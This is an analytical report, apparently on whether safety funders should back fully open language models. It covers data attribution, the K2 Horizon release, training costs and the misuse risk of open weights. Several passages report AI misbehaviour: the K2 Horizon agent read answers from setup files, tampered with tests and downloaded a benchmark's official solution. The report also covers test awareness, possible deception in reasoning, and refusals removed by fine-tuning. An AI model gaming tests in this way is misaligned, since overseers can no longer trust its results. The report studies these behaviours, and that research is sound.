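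It is now fairly clear that a rise in Qwen's MATH-500 score doesn't by itself show better reasoning, and that Qwen had probably seen the benchmark. Researchers still dispute how much of the 21.4-point gain came from recall, the prompt format or a half-learned skill. One could test this by giving Olmo 3 7B two versions of mid-training, identical except that one includes the MATH-500 problems and answers, and then running reinforcement learning with random rewards on both. By the formula used earlier for Olmo 3, each 100-billion-token mid-training run would take about 2,900 H100-hours. Three seeds for each version would cost about $35,000 at $2 an hour, not counting the reinforcement learning. The experiment can't use Qwen, because nobody can reliably remove MATH-500 from it. Olmo 3's checkpoints and data already exist, so no new pretraining run is needed.

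### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Preference training made Olmo more capable in general but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. According to Ai2 (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs of answers in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire then tried targeted changes meant to reduce harmful compliance without losing the general improvement.

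Goodfire's method forecasts which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or weaken before anyone trains on it. Goodfire reports that the forecasts account for about 90% of the variation in what the model learns (R² of 0.9). The dataset has around 260,000 pairs, too many for anyone to find the ones responsible for a change by reading. The method also found changes that no one would have thought to test for, such as Olmo becoming more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Standard safety tests cover only the behaviours their designers thought of, so they could miss a more dangerous change that was just as unexpected.

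An earlier study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, examined OLMo 2 7B, which preference training had taught to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. The researchers used probes to flag the preference pairs responsible, removed them and retrained the model, and the harmful behaviour fell significantly. The retraining makes this stronger evidence that those pairs caused the behaviour.

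Both Goodfire and Ai2 have something to promote here, so an independent replication would be valuable. The studies also didn't require a full release. The researchers used the preference data, the training recipe and the checkpoint from before preference training. Alibaba or DeepSeek could allow the same work by publishing those parts, without releasing a pretraining corpus. Even Ai2's release leaves some origins hidden, as with DR Tulu 2, because Ai2 generated many of the preferred answers with Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones with Qwen3 0.6B.

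Pretraining data matters more for questions about where a broad ability comes from. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty studied the origins of Olmo 3's social reasoning, its ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. They used influence functions, which estimate how a little more training on a document z would change the loss on a test question q. The standard formula is

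influence(z, q) ≈ −∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where the two ∇L terms show how the losses on the question and the document respond to changes in the weights, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative value means that the document helps with the question.

Researchers sampled 5.68 million of the about 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's data pool (about 0.45%), spread over 576 categories, and added up each category's influence on four benchmarks. Results on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support conversations and other writing about people. Results on the other three benchmarks, including one on social science, depended more on explanatory text such as technical documentation.

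They then made Olmo 3 unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category. Its SocialIQA score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. That supports the influence estimates, but unlearning can damage a model in ways that leaving out the documents from the start would not. Manipulating people requires social reasoning, so the method could be useful for safety, though this study didn't test manipulation.

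### The least release that each question needs

Research questions differ a lot in how much of a model's history they require.

| Research question | Least release that answers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which internal parts carry a behaviour, and can engineers suppress it? | Final weights | Yan and colleagues on Qwen |
| Does a trained habit survive further fine-tuning? | Final weights | Baines and colleagues' charter experiment |
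| Has the model memorised a public test? | Final weights for strong evidence, training data for a direct check | Wu and colleagues on MATH-500 |
| When in pretraining did an ability appear? | Pretraining checkpoints | Mao and colleagues on OLMo 2 |
| Which stage of post-training introduced a habit? | A checkpoint from each stage | Olmo models before and after preference training |
| Which examples taught the habit? | Post-training data, the recipe and the preceding checkpoint | Goodfire on OLMo 2 |
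| Which kinds of text support a broad ability? | Pretraining data and weights | The Georgia Tech study of Olmo 3 |
| Would the behaviour disappear without certain documents? | A new run, from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint | The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* |
| Would the behaviour return with another random seed? | A new run | PolyPythias |

For the first two rows, a funder gets more from paying researchers to study existing open-weight models than from paying for a new one. A stronger open-weight model is usually a better subject because it can do more of the things that worry people.

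The work in the middle rows requires open data or checkpoints, but some of it can use Pythia, Olmo or Apertus, which are already available. The value of a new fully open model depends on what it adds to these and to Llama and Qwen. A second 7B model much like Olmo 3 would add little, but one that differs in size, architecture or training method could allow new comparisons. So could a pair of models that differ in a single ingredient, which the experiments in the last rows require.

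A funder could also ask a company to release more of what it already has. Publishing a preference dataset or a few intermediate checkpoints takes very little computing compared with training a model, though the company may have legal and commercial objections. A grant to check and host such a release could let researchers answer some of the questions in the middle rows for far less money than a new training run.

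### Whether free weights will keep coming

Researchers who rely on free weights are counting on companies to keep releasing them, and Meta can evidently reverse its policy in either direction within months. Researchers have often used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as their comparison model, as Wu and colleagues did. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a new family, Muse, as Axios reported, and it didn't release the weights of the first model, Muse Spark. In August it released the weights of another Muse model, Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times.

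Chinese companies are now the main source of strong free weights. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro came first among open-weight models in a comparison SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026, ahead of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which are also Chinese. Several companies are competing, so the supply doesn't depend on any one of them, but they could all face the same pressure if Chinese or American rules changed or if giving away models stopped making commercial sense. Ai2 cites American researchers' growing reliance on foreign models as a reason to support open science in the United States.

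Licences protect researchers' use of the models they already have. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the model. Alibaba can't revoke that licence for people who follow its terms. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Llama's licence has more conditions, including one that requires very large companies to ask Meta for permission. A company can choose stricter terms for its next model, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

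If releases stopped, research on free weights would continue, but on ageing models. This already happens to some extent, since the random-reward dispute of 2025 and 2026 was largely about a model from 2024. Old weights would still be adequate for testing many interpretability tools, but less useful for learning how newer training methods affect behaviour.

Companies may also continue to release weights but leave out parts that researchers need. Alibaba published Qwen3 32B without its base model, as Ai2 notes in its comparison with Olmo 3. A researcher can still examine or fine-tune the finished model, but can't post-train the base model differently and compare the results.

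Fully open projects offer some insurance against losing access to these models, mainly because they keep a team, working code and usable data together. Ai2 could not quickly replace the strongest Chinese models if they disappeared, but it could keep training models for researchers to study. A funder who puts the chance of such a loss at one in ten should count about a tenth of the benefit of having a replacement. That would rarely justify a run costing tens of millions of dollars unless the model also allowed experiments that existing models do not.

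## K2 Horizon: full openness at 375 billion parameters

Most fully open models have been too weak to do what worries safety researchers about the strongest systems, such as carrying out long computer tasks without supervision. In September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a family of six much stronger models with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI, IFM's parent university, called it the largest fully open release in AI history, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026).

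### What IFM trained

The 375B flagship is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers have 192 experts, and each token passes through eight of these plus one that all tokens share, so only 23.6 billion parameters are active per token. IFM pretrained the model on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained it on another 1.9 trillion, according to its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). IFM then trained five copies by reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of task. It merged the copies and fine-tuned the result on 330 billion tokens of worked examples.

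Because so few parameters are active, the flagship was cheaper to train than its size suggests. Counting only active parameters, the usual formula gives

6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

for pretraining, or about twice as many as Olmo 3 32B needed. K2 Horizon's own 32B model isn't sparse and trained on 22 trillion tokens, so it took about twice as many operations as the flagship.

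IFM trained the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B models on the same 22-trillion-token corpus, so comparisons between them, unlike Olmicro's, don't mix the effects of size and data. The 36B model is sparse, with under 5 billion active parameters, and at the end of pretraining it trailed the 32B model by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four benchmarks. Researchers can use the pair to test whether a behavior depends on a model's total size or on the number of parameters active for each token. The flagship doesn't fit into the same comparison because it trained on less text and IFM changed its data mixture about halfway through pretraining.

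### How complete the release is

At launch, the release was less complete than the announcement suggested. The flagship's model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, stated that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the links to the pretraining and mid-training data returned an access error the day after launch. The 7B model's card already listed its checkpoints as public.

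By November, IFM's own inventory had grown to 380 checkpoints (68 of them for the flagship), 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data, 17 code repositories, and logs from 58 training runs. Cornelißen's check came too early to confirm this list.

IFM's inventory still omits the mid-training and post-training data and lists only the software that produced them. Another team could run that software, but the language models that write the examples would produce different text. This gap matters for safety research. IFM introduced examples of agents at work during mid-training, so outsiders can't search the exact text from which the model learned to act as an agent.

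Users of the checkpoints also need to watch for temporary dips in benchmark scores. During mid-training, the 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by about 28 points and recovered by the next checkpoint. The training loss showed no matching jump. Researchers who tested only that checkpoint could have mistaken the dip for a lasting change.

### How it compares with other models

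IFM measured K2 Horizon's scores itself. For the other models, it used scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, when available and ran its own tests otherwise. Cornelißen found no independent measurements of K2 Horizon on the day after launch. All the tests in the table are part of Artificial Analysis's index.

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Qwen3.8 27B (open-weight) | GPT-5.6 Terra (closed) | Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) |
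|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks in a computer terminal) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service with tools) | 34.0 | 34.6 | 48.0 | 28.7 | 37.3 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.7 | 50.5 | 44.7 | 50.1 | 53.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 33.9 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 22.9 | 16.9 |

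IFM compared the flagship with four large open-weight models and stressed that it came first or second on most agent and coding tests. It came first on two, neither of which is in Artificial Analysis's index, so IFM probably tested both its own model and the others on them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat the flagship on every test in the index except the one for avoiding made-up answers.

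The Qwen3.8 27B scores come from a different part of the report, where IFM compares that model with its own 32B model. The much smaller Qwen model beats the flagship on six of the nine results IFM gives for both. Someone who needs only strong free weights therefore has little reason to choose K2 Horizon. The comparison also leaves out the strongest closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced on the same day.

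### A public run and a private one

Apertus 1.5, the Swiss model family released in October 2026, shows how public funding can keep an older open model useful. Its developers continued pretraining the 2025 models on text, images and audio, using about 4 trillion tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B. Xu and colleagues report a training speed of 5,474 tokens per second on each GPU, which must refer to the 8B model, since no current GPU could train a 70B model that fast. At that speed, the 8B model needed about 200,000 GPU-hours. With the same efficiency, the 70B model would have needed about 890,000. Together, the two runs would cost $2.2 million to $4.4 million at $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, before post-training.

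Training the original 70B model on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times as many as pretraining K2 Horizon's flagship. Updating the 70B model took about 13% as much computing as the original training. This saving has a drawback for research, because the updated model inherits its predecessor's design and whatever it learned from the earlier data.

Arcee's 400B model, Trinity Large, is the best private-sector cost comparison. Its training run used 2,048 B300s for 33 days, or 1.62 million GPU-hours. At $8 an hour that would cost $13 million, so the budget of about $20 million probably covered more than the main run. Mint reports that Arcee has about 30 staff. Arcee released the model's weights but not its training corpus, so it did not need to prepare a full record for outsiders.

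### What a philanthropic run would cost

The technical report's description of the cluster lists Nvidia H200s but not the number of GPUs or a price. The estimate below is for one model like the flagship. Training the flagship and its five smaller relatives took nearly four times as many operations as training the flagship alone.

Pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning together needed about 2.45 × 10²⁴ operations. On H200s running at 35% of peak speed, that would take just under 2 million GPU-hours. H100s have the same peak speed. The 35% figure is an assumption, but it's close to the 33% implied by DeepSeek V3's published GPU-hours.

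The estimate adds 50% for crashes and long texts. Olmo 3's pretraining needed a third more GPU-hours than the formula predicts, and IFM had to rewind the flagship's pretraining to an earlier checkpoint 40 times. IFM also trained the flagship on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, for which the attention layers alone can need several times the computation that the formula includes. Reinforcement learning adds another 10%, slightly more than its share in Olmo 3 32B. The total is about 3.2 million GPU-hours.

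| Item | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $8 million | $13 million | 3.2 million hours at $2.50 with a discount, or at the public price of $4 |
| Development | $8 million | $60 million | As much computing as the final run if the team reuses a published recipe, or 4.6 times as much, as for Olmo 3 |
| Synthetic data | $0 | $4 million | Reuse of IFM's data, or 10 trillion new tokens at 3,000 per second per GPU |
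| Staff | $6 million | $24 million | 30 person-years at $200,000, or 60 at $400,000 |
| Evaluation | $1 million | $5 million | 7% of the cost of the final run and development |
| Storage and one server for a year | $0.2 million | $0.3 million | All 68 checkpoints and eight GPUs |
| Total | About $23 million | About $106 million | |

Most of the range comes from development costs. A team that followed IFM's recipe closely could stay near the low figure, close to Arcee's budget, but a near-copy of K2 Horizon would give researchers little that is new. Repeating the final run with one ingredient changed would cost $8 million to $13 million plus some staff time, and would provide the matched pair of runs that the existing release lacks.

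### How soon a large open model falls behind

K2 Horizon launched behind the best open-weight models, and competing developers were already releasing newer ones. By the end of August, Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to the strongest large model in IFM's comparison. GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 all appeared within the first eight months of 2026. Inkling, an American open-weight model with 975 billion parameters released in July, trailed K2 Horizon on 13 of 18 measures by September.

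Earlier fully open models were also behind at launch. *K2-V2* (2025), IFM's paper on K2 Horizon's predecessor, describes the model as approaching the performance of Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba had released about seven months earlier.

At this pace, a philanthropically funded model that matched the best open-weight models at release would probably stay level with them for two or three months, and might stay within one generation of them for about six months. These are rough guesses based on a few release dates. The model would probably trail the best closed systems from the start.

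The delay begins before release, because the team has to settle the design and most of the data months earlier. IFM took nine months to get from K2-V2 to K2 Horizon. A safety project that needs a near-frontier model should have its experiments ready before training ends. Studies of how training shapes behaviour can wait longer, since researchers still use Pythia for them.

### Which safety questions need a model this large

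Long agentic tasks need less scale than one might expect. K2 Horizon's 7B model solves 44.6% of Terminal-Bench tasks, close to the 46.1% the flagship solved before its final fine-tuning, although the test settings differed somewhat. A safety team can therefore study many agent behaviours in the 7B model, which has 70 public checkpoints and costs far less to retrain than the flagship.

IFM also found that resistance to hidden instructions and some jailbreaks, and the wrongful refusal of harmless requests, stayed roughly flat across the six model sizes. It attributes these weaknesses to the training recipe, which makes the small models the better place to look for a fix. However, models below 7B were noticeably worse at recognising physical hazards and resisting flattery.

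IFM has used the flagship's checkpoints to track how one agent behavior changed during training. When a command hung, early versions of the model often sent one interrupt after another. This happened in 12.9% of Terminal-Bench attempts after mid-training and 11.6% after reinforcement learning, but in less than 1% after the first phase of supervised fine-tuning.

The training data may explain this. In the fine-tuning examples that used the test's software, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed unchanged output. The last stage of mid-training contained 446 similar turns, and the agent waited in none of them. IFM didn't retrain the model without those fine-tuning examples, so the evidence is convincing but correlational. Outsiders can test the checkpoints, but they can't repeat the count because IFM didn't publish the text.

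A safety team could study cheating in the same way. IFM had another AI model review the 500 Terminal-Bench attempts that the finished flagship passed. The reviewing model flagged 24 of them, on ten of the 89 tasks, as exploiting the test instead of solving the task as intended. In some, the flagship read answers left in setup files, and in two it tampered with what the tests ran. IFM audited only the finished model, so the audit doesn't show when the cheating began.

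Auditing ten checkpoints would require 7,120 attempts. If each took half an hour and one eight-GPU server ran sixteen at a time, they would use about 1,800 GPU-hours and cost roughly $7,000, plus the fee for the reviewing model. Some early checkpoints would probably solve too few tasks to be informative.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is a better argument for the flagship. In one of the flagged attempts, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover. It reasoned that the setup files might be online if the task came from "a public benchmark repo", then found and downloaded the official solution. This took knowledge of how benchmarks work and the skill to exploit it, and a small model may have neither. One transcript doesn't show how often the flagship suspects a test, or whether that suspicion makes it behave better. Researchers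 could measure both by giving successive checkpoints the same task twice, labelled once as a test and once as ordinary work.

Studying deception in reasoning models also requires a capable model, but K2 Horizon is poorly suited to showing where deception comes from. About 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining text are synthetic, including 1.2 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning written by Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Much of the final fine-tuning data came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. If K2 Horizon's written reasoning hid the model's real aims, it might have copied the habit from one of these other models, whose training data are private. Reinforcement learning might also have strengthened a habit that was already there. Telling these explanations apart would require a control model trained without the borrowed reasoning, and a pair of 7B models would be an affordable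 place to start.

Outside researchers have had little time to try any of this, because IFM published the full inventory only in November. IFM's own studies of the flagship's checkpoints covered competence but not deception or evaluation awareness.

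## Whether safety-funded open models would spread dangerous capabilities

IFM put K2 Horizon's weights online, so researchers can study them and attackers can use them. If a safety funder paid for a stronger model of this kind, releasing it might add to capability diffusion, the spread of dangerous abilities to more people through published weights, data or methods. The size of the effect would depend on what attackers can already download.

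### What a release gives away

A company that serves a model through an API can look for misuse, close accounts, strengthen its safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up these options, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

Refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while largely preserving its abilities. Attackers may not need to retrain a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese open-weight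 model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits.

Open models also give attackers privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that hackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets, and that this risk held many of them back. Hackers who run a capable model on their own machines avoid this risk.

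A fully open release can also help other developers train a similar model.

### Measuring the added harm

A model can be useful to attackers and still add little danger if they already have something as good. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could do without it. As a rough formula,

added harm ≈ (h₁ − h₀) · L

where h₀ is the monthly harm people would cause with existing tools, h₁ is the monthly harm once the new model is free, and L is the number of months until someone else releases an equally capable free model. Nobody can measure h₀ or h₁ well. But the formula separates two things that a funder can estimate: whether the model is better for attackers than what they have, and for how long.

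Attackers' existing tools include closed models, because monitoring doesn't stop all misuse. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used its Claude models. A new model that was no more capable than existing tools but much cheaper to run could still increase h₁. A full-length run of one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

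Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI applied a marginal-risk test, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the level it calls High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It answered no to both questions.

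Wallace and colleagues had trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On most of OpenAI's own tests, it still scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model rated below High. On biology tests run by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. The team concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models.

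OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added beyond them. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the results cover models from mid-2025.

A purely marginal test also passes every model that is only slightly better than the best free one, even though ten such releases in a row can add up to a large increase in danger. A funder can prevent this by also setting an absolute limit, as OpenAI does with its question about the High level.

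### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models trail the world's best model in general capabilities. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capability index and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average time between the two dates was four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the earlier best model, not just close enough that chance could explain the difference. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

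Epoch AI acknowledges that both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their strongest models. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro supports the first point. The model looked about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but was eight months behind on CAISI's set, which includes private tests.

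To test cybersecurity skills, AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and on the simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. *Open-weight models*, a page of Epoch AI's findings, gives a similar gap for GLM-5.3, the next model in the series.

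| Evaluator | Open model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available each day | General ability | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
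| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

AISI put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so its measurements suggest that the gap in cybersecurity has narrowed. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July and ranked it above GLM-5.2 in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was given 41 known flaws in Chrome's software and failed to use any of them to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models succeeded with 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest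 American models. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

Open models have since become more dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Attackers already have a strong free model, so a weaker one is less likely to add to what they can do.

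### Three sizes of run

A suite of models with up to 3 billion parameters gives attackers practically no new capability, so h₁ equals h₀ in the formula. Olmicro 2.7B is worse at mathematics and code than Qwen2.5 3B, a much older open-weight model, so anyone who wants a small model for hacking already has better free options.

The same is usually true at 32 billion parameters, where even K2 Horizon's model scores lower than the smaller Qwen3.8 27B on most tests run on both. The matched 32B pair proposed earlier for testing data filters would be even weaker.

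Specialised training is the exception. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai improved on GLM-5.2's coding and agentic work solely by fine-tuning it. If a safety team trained a 32B model to hack in order to study it, that model might likewise overtake general models at hacking. The marginal-risk test should therefore cover the skill the model was trained for, whatever its average score.

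A run that produced the best open model would be much riskier, but a funder is unlikely to pay for one by accident. Even K2 Horizon's flagship trails GLM-5.2 on nearly every test reported for both. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than twice as many as the flagship, and Moonshot AI has released stronger models since.

If a funder did succeed, its model might lead other open models for two or three months before a company caught up. With open models six months behind in cybersecurity, a two-month lead would cut defenders' preparation time from six months to four. For most kinds of crime, the short lead would limit the added harm. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a single successful attack during those two months could outweigh all the benefits of the research.

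### The argument over near-frontier releases

The argument against funding such a model is that money meant to reduce risk would give defenders less time to prepare, and nobody could undo the release if it proved to be a mistake. The research gain would also be modest, because most experiments can use freely available weights or smaller models. That gain is a safety funder's only reason to take the risk, whereas a company might also earn money from it.

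People who want limits on open weights have made parts of this case in 2026, though mostly about companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI as saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* quotes Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Anthropic's chief executive takes a narrower view in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), calling open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and saying the company has never advocated a ban.

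Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by contrast, wants the United States to develop more open models. Mint reports that Nvidia signed an open letter in July asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Both companies have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

Supporters of open models argue that wider scrutiny makes everyone safer. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told an audience in Lisbon that people can fix flaws they can see. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site Clem Delangue runs, has benefited from strong open weights. It used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. But fixing a flaw in a model's next version doesn't fix copies of the old one, and Papadatos replies that a hospital can't change tactics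 in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Defenders already have GLM-5.2 and its successor, so a philanthropically funded model of similar strength would help them as little as it would help attackers.

Concentration of power is a more serious concern. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing it the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are currently a greater danger than the models themselves. Cato's argument is about what the law should forbid, so it doesn't count against a funder who spends the money elsewhere. Seger's argument does apply to funders, but one model that falls behind within months would do little to spread power. A steady series of competitive models might do more,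 but it would cost far more than a single run.

The most common reply is that others will release strong models anyway. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that because Chinese models are dominant, the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. A safer model could protect ordinary users who adopt it, but attackers can keep using whichever free model serves them best.

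The supply of free models may not last. In July, Xi Jinping called for both openness and control, and Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance them (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). In August, Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), but it published the weights by the end of the month.

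If companies keep releasing strong weights, a philanthropic model adds little risk, but its weights add little for research. If they stop, L could grow from months to years, and the model would be most valuable as a replacement just when releasing it would be most dangerous. Funding a leading open model as insurance against the loss of free weights therefore makes sense only if the funder can keep control of the model's weights when companies stop releasing theirs.

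The training data and checkpoints are useful even when a model is well behind the best open-weight models and adds very little risk. This favours fully open runs below the frontier over runs meant to produce a leading model.

### Publishing methods is a separate decision

Publishing a training recipe helps different people than publishing a model's weights. Someone planning a cyberattack can use finished weights the same day, but a recipe is useless without a large cluster and people who know how to run it. Wallace and colleagues assumed that their attacker could afford more than a million dollars of computing but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. A good recipe would make that training easier, though the attacker could still save years of work by downloading a model.

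The people who gain most from published methods are therefore other developers, including governments. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian state will build models more powerful than America's, and he doesn't think it matters whether that state releases them. For someone with this worry, the publication of a new training method matters more than the release of another set of weights. But Chinese companies already build stronger models than any fully open project does, so they probably have little to learn from a recipe like Olmo 3's. They could benefit more from a discovery that made the largest runs much cheaper.

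Judging by GLM-5.3, post-training methods deserve the most care. If fine-tuning alone can make an existing model much better at exploiting software, others could use a published recipe and dataset to do the same to any strong open-weight model. A project could therefore spread a dangerous ability without releasing any weights. By contrast, a filtered pretraining corpus or a set of early checkpoints is of almost no use to an attacker.

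A funder can decide separately whether each part of a training run should be published. It could require the team to publish all the pretraining data, code and checkpoints, but ask it to withhold any post-training data that teaches hacking. Researchers could then trace most behaviours to their sources, but not the hacking skill. *Deep Ignorance* similarly published its models but withheld the hazardous documents.

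### Release policies short of full openness

Four policies reduce the risk while preserving different amounts of research.

| Policy | Research it preserves | Research it prevents or delays | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, then full release | Nearly everything outside the removed subject | Work on how models learn that subject | Makes the model less useful for that subject only |
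| Delayed release | Everything, after the delay | Work that needs a current model | Removes most of the added risk if an equal free model appears first |
| Vetted access | Most experiments on weights and checkpoints, by approved teams | Replication by outsiders without approval | Lets the host monitor use and withdraw access |
| Gated download | Nearly everything | Almost nothing | Records who agreed to the rules |

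Xu and colleagues explain that users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the finished Apertus 1.5 models, and that the developers can then send them updates. The intermediate checkpoints are gated in the same way, while the data and code are openly available. Getting through the gate takes researchers a few minutes. It won't stop an attacker, who can lie on the form or get a copy from someone else, since the Apache 2.0 licence allows sharing. Still, gating suits a model that adds little risk, because it lets the developers warn users about serious faults.

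Unlike monitoring, filtering the training data still has some effect after the weights have spread. It would probably work less well for hacking than it did for hazardous biology, because hacking skills are also useful in ordinary programming. Removing enough code to make a model bad at writing exploits would also make it a poor subject for studying agents.

Vetted access gives the most control over a dangerous model, but its research value depends on what visitors may do. Sending prompts is no better than using an API, but visitors who can run their own code on the weights, inspect every checkpoint and fine-tune copies that stay on the server can do almost everything a download would allow. The host needs staff to review applications and spare GPUs for the experiments. Small groups without connections are the most likely to end up without access, and a single leak of the weights would have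 the same effect as an ordinary release.

Delaying a model's release is less of a problem for research on training, which can wait, than for a company. The length of the delay should depend on what other developers release. A fixed delay of three months would be needlessly long if a stronger, freely available model appeared after three weeks, and too short if none appeared. During the delay, approved researchers could study the model on the developer's servers.

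Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI labs legal protection to cooperate on security. In return, the labs would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. A philanthropic funder could require the same kind of evaluation in its grant agreement. It may have to find the evaluators itself, because the White House's voluntary review of cyber risk covers only closed models so far, according to The Next Web.

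Evaluators would need to try to make a copy of the model as dangerous as possible and test that, because attackers won't limit themselves to the released version. For a near-frontier model, a test as thorough as OpenAI's could cost more than a million dollars in computing. A 3B suite wouldn't justify that expense, because a comparison with existing small models already shows that attackers have better ones.

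## How much research the open models have produced

The case for funding an open run depends on the research that follows, so funders will want to know how much there has been. Citations and downloads are easy to collect but include a lot that isn't research. Counts of papers that ran the model, and of safety decisions that changed because of those papers, are more informative but take more work to compile.

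### What citations count

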